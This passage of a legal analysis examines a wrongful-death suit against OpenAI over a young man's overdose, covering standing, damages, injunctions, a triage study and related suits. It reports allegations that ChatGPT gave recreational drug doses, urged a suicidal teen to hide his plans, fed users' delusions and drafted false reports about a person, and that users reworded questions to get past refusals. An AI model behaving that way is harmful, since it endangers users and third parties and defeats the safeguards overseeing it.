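The statute gives the right to sue first to a dead person's spouse, domestic partner and children. No report mentions Nelson having any of these. If he had none, the right goes to whoever would inherit from him without a will, which in California means his parents. Turner-Scott, as his mother, can therefore sue whether or not she depended on him.

A stepfather does not inherit from his stepson in this way, however close they were. In *Steed v. Imperial Airlines* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that a girl could not sue over the death of a stepfather who had never adopted her. The legislature later added stepchildren who depended on the person who died, but the list of dependants quoted by Plaintiff Magazine still includes only parents, not stepparents. Advocate Magazine's *Wrongful death* explains that "dependent" refers to financial support, so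 even if a judge read "parents" to include Scott, Scott would have to show that he relied on Nelson for money. Nelson was a 19-year-old student and almost certainly depended on Scott instead.

Scott would have a claim if he had adopted Nelson, and might have one if he could establish that he was Nelson's legal parent, for example by showing that he took Nelson into his home as a child and openly treated him as his own. California allows a child to have more than two legal parents. Another provision treats some stepparents as parents where a legal barrier prevented adoption, but it only lets the child inherit from the stepparent, not the stepparent from the child. Scott could not sue as a guardian while Turner-Scott is alive, because a guardian can sue only if the parents are dead.

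Scott's status is unclear from the available accounts of the complaint. PPC Land calls the plaintiffs "parents and stepparents", which suggests that the complaint may identify him as a stepfather, but neither PPC Land nor Tech Justice Law's press release mentions whether he adopted.

If Scott has no legal tie to Nelson, the judge should dismiss him from the wrongful-death claim, but Turner-Scott could still pursue it. OpenAI would then avoid paying damages, possibly substantial, for Scott's loss of his stepson's companionship.

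Neither PPC Land nor ABC15 mentions Nelson's biological father, but if he is alive, he would normally be an heir alongside Turner-Scott. California generally requires heirs to bring their wrongful-death claims in a single action, so the plaintiffs would have to include him, if necessary by naming him as a defendant in form only.

Inheritance also determines who can bring the survival action, as Nelson's successor, if the estate has no representative. The successor must file a sworn statement of the right to sue. One person can bring both claims, as a mother does "individually and as successor-in-interest" in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Scott could be a successor without being a parent if Nelson had left him property in a will, though few 19-year-olds make one, and a will would not give him a wrongful-death claim.

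### Nelson's pain and suffering

The survival action almost certainly cannot recover damages for Nelson's suffering before he died, because his family sued too late. For most of its modern history, California has excluded pain and suffering from survival actions. The law firm Gordon Rees' article *The End of Pain and Suffering Damages in California Survival Actions* gives two traditional reasons: suffering is personal to the victim and does not reduce the value of the estate, and any award would be too speculative when the victim cannot testify. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers call this a "death discount" because a defendant may owe less if the victim dies.

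In 2021, after the pandemic left courts with large backlogs, the legislature suspended the exclusion. Successors could recover for pain, suffering or disfigurement if they filed on or after January 1, 2022 and before January 1, 2026. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* is stamped as filed on August 26, 2025, so the Raines can seek damages for Adam's suffering. The deadline had already passed when Jain contacted Turner-Scott in 2026, and Nelson's family filed more than four months after the window closed.

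The legislature nearly gave them more time. The original bill would have removed the exclusion permanently, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 29 (Laird)* (2025). Lawmakers then reduced it to an extension until 2030, and finally to a one-year extension. The one-year version, set out in the California Legislature's *Civil actions* (2025), would still have covered a suit filed in May 2026. Four days after the final amendment, the Assembly moved the bill to its inactive file. Peverini (2025), in *Wrapping up CAOC's legislative year*, accused Assembly leaders of using the bill as leverage on another issue. Her account is not neutral, because she was writing for the lawyers' association that sponsored the bill.

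Lawmakers could have taken up the bill again in 2026, but it was still inactive in early August. The old exclusion applies to Nelson's case unless they revived the bill in the last weeks of the session and extended it to suits already on file. DLA Piper's *SB 447 has expired* (2026) adds that families cannot get around the date by adding a survival claim to an older wrongful-death suit, because the two claims concern different injuries.

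Nelson described his symptoms in writing as he felt them, so his inability to testify is a weak justification for the exclusion here. But it is uncertain how much the family has lost because of the exclusion. He may have fallen asleep before his breathing failed, so damages for his final hours might have been modest. A claim for months of worsening addiction could have been larger, though OpenAI would have disputed how much of it ChatGPT caused.

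The remaining damages are small. Nelson never reached a hospital that night, so there was no final medical bill, and the wages he lost between taking the drugs and dying would be negligible. His family might claim the cost of a ChatGPT subscription, if he paid for one, or of earlier treatment they can trace to the chatbot's advice.

### Punitive damages

The survival action is still worth bringing because it is how the family can seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. To win them under section 3294 of the Civil Code, the family must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. This means jurors would have to find it highly probable, not just more likely than not.

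Malice can mean either an intention to injure, which nobody attributes to OpenAI, or despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Oppression means despicable conduct that knowingly subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship. Fraud requires a deliberate lie or concealment intended to cause injury or deprive someone of property or legal rights. The allegations reported so far fit conscious disregard best. Even serious carelessness does not meet that standard. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have known of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it.

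The best-known California example involving a product is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture at low speed, but they went ahead with the design even though fixes were cheap. An appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from $125 million. Nelson's family has evidence that OpenAI knew its models could give wrong drug doses, but nothing yet public shows an executive rejecting a fix for that problem, though internal messages might. If staff warned that GPT-4o was giving out recreational doses and executives kept it that way to increase use, the case would look much more like *Grimshaw*. If they instead debated whether refusals put drug users at greater risk, a jury would have trouble calling the choice despicable.

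A company owes punitive damages for an employee's malicious conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent personally acted with malice, authorised or ratified the conduct, or knowingly kept an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court limited managing agents to people with substantial discretion over company policy, so a supervisor's title alone does not make someone a managing agent.

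Altman's alleged decision to overrule safety staff and shorten GPT-4o's testing could therefore matter even if the negligent-undertaking claim against him fails. As chief executive, he is plainly senior enough, while the family might have to argue that an engineer or a policy manager was. They would still need to connect him to each company they seek punitive damages from, because OpenAI's companies are legally separate.

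The launch allegations alone may not prove malice. Someone who cuts testing short may know that defects could remain without knowing of any particular danger. The family can reply that Altman could not avoid responsibility by refusing his staff the time to look for them. Tech Justice Law's Carrier complaint also quotes his response to Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's safety culture: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." The response shows he knew of the criticism within days of the launch, but a promise to improve is not evidence of indifference unless the family can show that he did little to keep it. What OpenAI's officers knew by May 2025 may be better evidence of malice than what Altman decided a year earlier.

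The small losses left in the survival action could also limit punitive damages. California plaintiffs need some actual harm to support punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the only compensation were a few months' subscription fees, a punitive award of nine times that amount would still be trivial.

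The family has a reasonable answer, because the survival statute, as printed in the California Legislature's *CA SB447*, allows the punitive damages Nelson could have recovered "had the decedent lived". If he had lived, he could have claimed for his suffering. In *Rufo v. Simpson* (2001), an appeals court upheld $25 million in punitive damages for the estates of Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, which had been awarded compensation for little more than damaged clothing. That case involved deliberate killings and was decided before *State Farm*. But after *State Farm*, another California appeals court recognised in *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003) that strict ratios could make it cheaper for a company to kill people than to injure them. A judge would probably consider the death itself when deciding how large an award could be.

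### The deadline and the missing sum

California typically gives wrongful-death plaintiffs two years from the date of death to sue, according to Shouse Law Group's *CCP 377.60*. The family sued 346 days after Nelson died, well within that limit. Shouse gives three years for medical malpractice but omits that the limit is one year from discovering the injury if that comes first. The malpractice rule protects licensed providers, so it should not apply to OpenAI, and the suit would have met that deadline anyway.

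The survival action has a separate deadline. For each injury, the family generally has the same two years to sue that Nelson would have had, or until six months after his death if that is later. They filed one day before the second anniversary of GPT-4o's release, so they can include any harm the model caused him from its first day. Their lawyers may have chosen the date for that reason.

PPC Land reports that the complaint seeks compensatory and punitive damages but states no amount. California bars plaintiffs from stating an amount in a complaint for personal injury or wrongful death, and from specifying an amount of punitive damages in any complaint, so the omission doesn't indicate how much the family wants. Nippon Life could demand $10 million in punitive damages because it sued in federal court in Chicago. OpenAI can ask Nelson's family for a separate statement of the damages they seek,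 which they must provide within 15 days. Plaintiffs ordinarily send that statement to the defendant without filing it in court, so the figure may not become public.

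## The unfair-competition claim and the court orders sought

Nelson's parents need their claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to get a court order requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. A wrongful-death claim concerns a past harm and ordinarily results in damages, which would not oblige OpenAI to change the product. A judge decides a UCL claim without a jury, and the orders the parents want would affect everyone who uses ChatGPT.

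### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

The UCL prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

Under the UCL, a business practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and private plaintiffs can sue over it even if that other law gives them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a private group bring a UCL claim over cigarette sales to minors, although the ban on those sales was a criminal statute. The parents can use section 2052, the ban on unlicensed medical practice, in the same way, along with section 4999.9 for OpenAI's current conduct. But if the judge decides that ChatGPT did not practise medicine, they cannot base a UCL claim on section 2052. In the Winters complaint, Tech Justice Law also invokes the licensing rules for psychologists,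 on the theory that ChatGPT used "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to change a user's feelings. That theory would be a poor fit for Nelson's questions about doses.

California courts have not agreed on what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some judges weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others require the practice to offend a policy found in a particular law. Still others ask whether it caused a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Winters's lawyers plead versions of the first two tests. The third would suit OpenAI better because it could argue that Nelson would have avoided the injury by heeding the caution about alcohol.

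A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive ordinary members of the public, whether or not the company meant to. Since *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a private plaintiff must also have relied on the deception. Winters's lawyers say GPT-4o misled him about its reliability and its "capacity for emotional intimacy". Nelson's parents would have more trouble showing reliance. Nelson trusted ChatGPT because it had access to the internet, and nothing reported so far traces that belief to a statement by OpenAI.

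### What Nelson or his parents lost

Until 2004, people could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) without having been harmed themselves, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Voters ended this with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. A son's death does not count as such a loss.

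The most promising loss to claim is the price of a ChatGPT subscription. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." The California Supreme Court held that a customer who would not have bought the lock without the label had lost money, even if the lock worked. If Nelson paid $20 a month for the standard plan from GPT-4o's launch until his death, he spent about $260. His successor would have to show that he would not have paid if he had known how unreliable the drug advice was. None of the press accounts establishes that he paid. If he had a free account, his lawyers could argue that he gave OpenAI valuable personal data, but judges have disagreed about whether that counts as lost property.

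His parents presumably paid for a funeral, which fits one of the losses listed in *Kwikset*, having to enter into a transaction that would otherwise have been unnecessary. OpenAI would reply that funeral costs are really injury damages. A judge may well agree, since otherwise almost any fatal accident involving a business could support a UCL claim.

Even a small loss is enough to sue under the UCL, and in *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010) the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff may seek an injunction without being entitled to any money back. The only money a private plaintiff can recover under the UCL is restitution, the return of what the defendant took. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the same court held that restitution does not cover a commission a company had only hoped to earn. Funeral costs might therefore let the parents seek an injunction, but OpenAI would not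 have to reimburse those costs, because it never received the money.

The injunction is the reason to bring the claim. California judges can also award legal fees to plaintiffs who enforce an important right for the public's benefit, and Winters's lawyers have asked for these fees.

### The five orders

PPC Land lists four court orders the parents seek. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026) reports a fifth, removing the model from consumer use. The technical steps and checks below are plausible ways to carry out each order.

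| Order | What OpenAI would have to do | How a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals for illicit-drug questions | Run a separate filter on questions and answers | An auditor sends test questions, many of them reworded, and counts the failures |
| Automatic ending of conversations in a medical crisis | Build a detector that reads the whole conversation for signs of an emergency and can close it | Clinicians write test conversations; OpenAI reports how often the detector acts |
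| Comprehensive safety warnings | Add text to the sign-up page, the chat window or the answers | Anyone can read them |
| Pause of ChatGPT Health until independent parties certify it | Disable the health feature and its links to medical records | The pause is visible to users; the certification needs an agreed standard |
| Removal of the model from consumer use | Keep GPT-4o out of ChatGPT and possibly out of other companies' apps | OpenAI swears to its list of available models |

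According to PPC Land, the refusal order would cover "illicit drug inquiries", but Xanax is legal with a prescription, and kratom was not a controlled drug in California when Nelson died. His last question might not have triggered a refusal unless ChatGPT treated him as having no prescription. The refusals sought in the Tech Justice Law complaint for Winters, filed ten weeks later, would instead cover "medical treatment and diagnoses inquiries". That wording would have covered Nelson's question, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling a parent how to treat a mild fever. A better order would require the narrower design discussed earlier, in which ChatGPT could explain drug interactions but not suggest recreational doses.

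Winters's lawyers also want refusals "that cannot be circumvented", which no filter can guarantee. A judge enforces an injunction by punishing contempt, so OpenAI would be in contempt the first time a user got around the refusals. An order that set a maximum failure rate on an agreed test would be easier to obey and enforce. OpenAI would still object on First Amendment grounds to any order that controls what ChatGPT may discuss.

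Ending a conversation automatically could make an emergency worse. ChatGPT's best answer on May 17 was its instruction to get help, which a detector would have prevented if it had closed the chat too early. It would be safer to stop ordinary answers but keep an emergency message and phone number on the screen. The detector would also have to recognise the emergency from ambiguous signs such as blurred vision and hiccups. OpenAI prefers a different approach. After the parents sued, it said in a blog post described by Ticong that it was training ChatGPT to notice "subtle or evolving cues" and respond by calming the situation, refusing harmful details or suggesting something safer.

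In the Tech Justice Law complaint, Michael Lines's lawyers argue that OpenAI could feasibly end conversations automatically because it already does so over copyright requests. Even if it does, this is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a program can compare an answer with the text of a known song but has no equivalent list of every way a person might describe an overdose.

The request for warnings is the easiest to justify. In *Consumers Union v. Alta-Dena Certified Dairy* (1992), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring a dairy to put health warnings on raw milk it had advertised as safe. The main objection is that warnings may do little good, given how many Nelson received.

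### Who would supervise OpenAI

California judges may decline a UCL case that would require them to act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear a claim about staffing at a chain of nursing homes, partly because the state health department was better placed to check each home. OpenAI could make a similar argument about safety filters that it revises every few weeks. But no agency oversees chatbots as the health department oversaw nursing homes, so the parents can argue that nobody will oversee them if the judge declines the case.

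*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a report on how such court orders might work, reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including federal consumer-protection orders and tobacco litigation. One of its co-authors, Meetali Jain, is a lawyer for the Nelsons, so the report is partly advocacy. It recommends an independent monitor with power to audit the company, a senior compliance officer with authority across departments, and measurements of whether users are safer. These could include a holdout experiment, which compares users who receive a change with a group who do not. Testing a drug-safety filter this way would raise an ethical problem, because OpenAI would have to leave some users without protection it believed they needed.

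Companies have accepted this kind of duty in settlements. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* describes a settlement with several states that binds Meta to new protections for young people on Facebook and Instagram, although decisions remain about how to evaluate them. A negotiated agreement would suit the Nelson case too, because engineers from both sides could work out details that a judge would struggle to write. If OpenAI fought the case to judgment, the judge would probably start with a requirement that is short and easy to verify, such as the warnings.

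### An order against a retired model

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, three months before the parents sued, as Engadget reports. California courts ordinarily forbid conduct that has ended only if it is likely to happen again. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), an appeals court applied that rule to the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), although the statute lets judges issue orders against anyone who "has engaged" in unfair competition.

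The parents can reasonably argue from OpenAI's history that GPT-4o might reach consumers again. In August 2025, the company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. When OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in 2026, it initially left it available to outside developers. A judge could therefore find some risk of a return, though OpenAI could remove most of that risk by promising under oath not to bring the model back.

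Winters's lawyers go further and ask the court to "permanently destroy" GPT-4o. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built from improperly obtained data, but the main objection to GPT-4o is how it behaved. Destroying it could hurt other plaintiffs, whose experts may want to run the model to see whether a different filter or instruction would have changed its answers.

The other orders do not depend on GPT-4o. If OpenAI's current models still give doses for recreational drug use when a user rewords the question, retiring GPT-4o has not ended the practice. The parents cannot prove this with logs from 2025, so they will need tests of the current ChatGPT.

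### Why the parents want ChatGPT Health paused

Nelson died before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026), so the service cannot have caused any loss that he or his parents suffered. OpenAI will say that his parents are using his death to attack an unrelated product.

The parents answer, in the Tech Justice Law press release, that "nothing has shifted in OpenAI's business practices". They would define the unfair practice as giving people personal medical advice without adequate testing, with GPT-4o and ChatGPT Health as two examples. Nelson's loss would then give them the right to challenge the practice, and the judge could stop it wherever it continued. The UCL's wording supports this argument because it authorises whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court also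 confirmed that a plaintiff who has lost money can seek an order that mainly protects the public.

Whether the practice is the same is partly a question of fact. OpenAI says it built the new service with hundreds of physicians, who wrote realistic scenarios and scoring guides for testing the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026). The parents need evidence that this process was as inadequate as the one they allege for GPT-4o, not just a claim that the company has not changed its habits.

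The order is also poorly matched to the danger. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI opened the service, under the name Health in ChatGPT, to US users aged 18 and over on the web and on iPhones. Users can connect hospital records and Apple Health data, then use them in a conversation by typing "@Health". EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* explains that the feature is now part of the main ChatGPT rather than a separate workspace. If a judge suspended only that feature, ChatGPT would lose access to the records but could still answer the question Nelson asked on May 31, when he had no records connected.

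A broader pause would cover those answers, and the parents may have asked for one. Insurance Journal reports a request to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, while Bloomberg Law refers to "healthcare-related products". Winters's lawyers ask for a pause of health products offered directly to consumers, "including ChatGPT-4o Health" (OpenAI has no product of that name). If that wording covered every medical answer, the order would affect the more than 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health each week. The judge would have to consider those who get useful advice as well as those at risk.

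Certification is also difficult because there is no accepted standard for how often a general chatbot may be wrong about medicine. The judge would need to choose the auditors, define a passing result and retain the final decision, since a private auditor should not have unlimited power to keep a company's product off the market. A workable order might require the model to reach a set score on emergency cases and be retested whenever OpenAI changed it.

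The service remained available after its July launch, and no court is reported to have paused it. SiliconANGLE reports that at launch free users received GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users received GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health questions. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT could still get medical questions wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports OpenAI's claim that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5, the generation free users were getting, on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of difficult health tasks.

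### The triage test

The main evidence cited against ChatGPT Health is a test of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Some of these cases described patients developing respiratory failure, which is close to what killed Nelson.

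Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the test in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each case using medical guidelines. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

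That asthma answer resembles ChatGPT's last advice to Nelson, when it warned him about the combination and then suggested the drug. This similarity supports the parents' argument that a newer OpenAI system had a similar fault. The researchers also found that messages directing suicidal users to crisis help appeared inconsistently, which is relevant to whether OpenAI could reliably end conversations in a crisis.

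The 960 responses came from 16 versions each of 60 cases, only some of them emergencies. Versions of the same case are not independent, so the responses provide less evidence than responses about 960 separate patients would. The cases were also written descriptions, so the test could not show what real patients would have asked or done next. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model.

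A later preprint gives that reply some support. David Fraile Navarro and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested five general-purpose models on a smaller set of similar cases. Several did much better when they answered in their own words than when they had to choose one of four letters, as the original test required. This result casts doubt on the Mount Sinai figure but does not provide a replacement, because the team did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

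Both studies also predate the July launch. When a judge considers a pause, the parents will need results for the model the service is using at that time. They could ask the judge to let their experts repeat the Mount Sinai cases with ordinary follow-up questions, which would address OpenAI's objection and provide an initial basis for a certification test.

(According to PPC Land, the parents also cite a newer model's failure to reach 70 percent on "realistic" conversations. That figure probably comes from HealthBench rather than from the triage study, so it is a share of points, not of patients.)

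### The order in Doe v. OpenAI

A San Francisco judge issued an order against OpenAI in a separate case a month before the parents sued. The plaintiff in that case, Jane Doe, says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), an urgent request from her lawyers, OpenAI's safety system had banned his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed the decision the next day and apologised to him. In November, Doe reported him to the company as her stalker. He was arrested in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats, and a court ordered his release on April 8, 2026.

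Doe sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer-lasting order, and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17, Bloomberg Law reports. California judges decide on such temporary orders by weighing how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether she would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other.

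Doe's case was strong on the second point. She described an immediate threat from one identifiable man, and Edelson PC argued that locking his account would not burden OpenAI. OpenAI had already suspended the account, on April 8 according to the company, although Doe's lawyers say it agreed only after they told it about their request. The judge could grant the order without deciding how ChatGPT should answer anyone else.

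Nelson's parents would find it much harder to get ChatGPT Health paused before trial. They cannot name the next person it will hurt, and a pause would take the service away from everyone who has connected their records. They would also normally have to post a bond to cover OpenAI's losses if the order proved wrong. Edelson PC asked the judge to waive the bond for Doe because locking one account would cost OpenAI nothing. The parents could not make that argument about a health service offered nationwide.

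Doe's longer-term requests are closer to the Nelson family's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she also wants OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and from producing diagnostic-style reports on identifiable people. Those orders would require a judge to set limits on what ChatGPT may tell its users, which the April order avoided.

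Florida has since asked for far more than either family. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that in September the state's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The parents would still have to show why a judge should pause one health feature before a jury has decided what caused their son's death, even if that request may look moderate by comparison.

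## The earlier suits and the coordinated proceeding

Nelson's parents sued less than nine months after the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, and most of their complaint follows a pattern that earlier plaintiffs set. The parents' lawyers, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, wrote many of those earlier complaints. Tech Justice Law helped Edelson PC, a plaintiffs' firm, prepare the first suit and later left the case. It then worked with the Social Media Victims Law Center to file seven more on a single day.

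### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued on August 26, 2025 over their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at 16. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it discussed methods with him and urged him to hide his plans from his family.

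The plaintiffs in the earlier suits blame features of GPT-4o that they say OpenAI built to make users dependent: persistent memory, a humanlike manner, sycophancy, constant prompts to continue and round-the-clock availability. Nelson's parents challenge the same features, except that they list the context window instead of availability. That change was sensible, since people would not consider round-the-clock availability a defect in a source of overdose advice.

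The Raines also say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm at all, and that this refusal might have saved their son if OpenAI had not removed it. On May 8, 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

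Nelson's parents describe a similar sequence for drugs, with early refusals, a looser instruction in May 2024 and a steep rise in messages. The Raines have better evidence on timing, because OpenAI made the February 2025 change two months before Adam died, while it was still updating GPT-4o. The May 2024 document came too late to shape the first version of the model.

Both families say that ChatGPT recognised a medical emergency and continued the conversation. Adam had uploaded photographs of injuries from an earlier attempt, so the Raines can argue that any reply except an instruction to get help was wrong. Nelson's parents have a harder argument about May 17, because someone who has taken too much of a drug may need to keep asking questions.

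Adam also subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, so his parents can show the lost money that an unfair-competition claim requires. Nelson's parents may not be able to show such a loss.

The Raines sued ten unidentified investors as well as the ten unidentified employees, alleging that the investors had pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o early. Nelson's parents appear to have sued neither group. OpenAI answered the Raines in November 2025 by denying causation, blaming misuse and calling ChatGPT a service. Nelson's parents can expect a similar answer.

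### The seven suits of November 6, 2025

Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven suits. Four concern the suicides of Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three are on behalf of survivors Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, who allege that ChatGPT fed delusions. All seven first used ChatGPT for ordinary purposes such as schoolwork, recipes or spiritual guidance.

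These complaints contain the same account of the launch that Nelson's parents later gave, including the single week of safety testing and the word "squeezed". The lawyers also alleged that OpenAI already had the technology to interrupt dangerous conversations and chose not to use it. Nelson's parents are asking the court to order a similar measure, which would automatically end conversations in a medical crisis.

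The families of the four people who died also pleaded negligence per se, which the Raines had not. All four relied on California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and Shamblin's parents added the law on involuntary manslaughter. The suicide law is difficult to use against a company because it requires a deliberate act, and no one at OpenAI is alleged to have wanted Shamblin to die. The medical licensing law that Nelson's parents use does not require an intention to harm the patient.

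The seven lived in Ontario and six states outside California, but sued in California because OpenAI has its headquarters there. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law of another state, such as Texas or Georgia, should govern parts of their claims. Nelson lived and died in California, so his family should avoid that dispute.

### What Nelson's parents added

McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the Shamblin suit, describes nine causes of action, the same number as in the Nelson complaint. All seven of the Raines' claims appear in both the Shamblin and Nelson suits.

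| Claim | Raine, August 2025 | Shamblin, November 2025 | Nelson, May 2026 | Shared or new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: defective design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Strict liability: failure to warn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Negligence: defective design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Negligence: failure to warn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Negligence per se | No | Aiding suicide; involuntary manslaughter | Practising medicine without a licence | New statute |
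| Negligent undertaking | No | No | Yes, against Altman | New |
| Unfair Competition Law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Wrongful death | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Survival action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Alleged harm | Suicide | Delusions and suicide | Accidental overdose | New |

An earlier version of the licensing theory appeared in Raine. The Raines' lawyers invoked California's licensing law for psychologists, but only in their unfair-competition claim, which cannot produce damages. Nelson's parents plead the alleged violation of the medical licensing law as negligence, so they can seek damages for it.

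The claim against Altman also reuses an allegation from the earlier suits. The Raines and the November plaintiffs had all sued him and alleged that he rushed GPT-4o's release, but they used that allegation to support the product and negligence claims. Nelson's lawyers made it the basis of a separate cause of action.

The accidental death matters more to the case than either new claim, because Nelson's parents avoid the special problems of proving causation after a suicide. However, their complaint follows the earlier suits in focusing on emotional dependence, which explains a long decline better than it explains one bad answer about Xanax. Their lawyers needed the licensing claim partly because the older claims did not quite fit what had gone wrong.

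### The murder-suicide in Connecticut

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Two law firms filed separate suits that December.

First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court through the law firm Edelson PC. Edelson PC (2026) says this was the first wrongful-death case to link a chatbot to a homicide and the first against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's belief that Adams, his mother, was a threat to him.

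Adams was not the user, but that does not by itself defeat a product claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, reasoning that they have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product. Causation is harder for the bank to prove, because Soelberg's decision to kill came between the chats and her death.

About three weeks later, another firm, Hagens Berman, sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's own estate, represented by Emily Lyons. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause her case while the state case went ahead. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI accused the family of shopping for a favourable court and trying to recover twice for the same events.

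Federal judges must normally hear cases within their jurisdiction. In *Colorado River* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed them to step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is handling essentially the same dispute. Richard Seeborg, the chief federal judge in San Francisco, refused to do so on April 13, 2026. In a five-page ruling quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that "there is doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter".

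Seeborg accepted that the two cases share important facts, but he thought they raise different questions about causation. A jury might find that GPT-4o led to Adams's death by encouraging paranoia, but not that it led to her son's death by encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. Seeborg did not decide whether either estate has a valid claim.

The ruling has only an indirect effect on Nelson's parents, who have one suit in one court. But a federal judge in the same city may now decide how California product law applies to GPT-4o before the state judge does. That decision would not bind the state court, but the losing side would have to explain why the state judge should disagree with it.

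### The shootings in Canada and Florida

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Edelson PC filed seven federal suits in Northern California on April 29, 2026, for families of the victims and for a 12-year-old who survived with severe injuries. The plaintiffs claim negligence, wrongful death, product liability and unfair competition, and allege that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack.

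Their main allegation is that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, and that a specialist team judged the threat credible and urged leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account without telling anyone. The shooter then opened another account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly the week before the suits.

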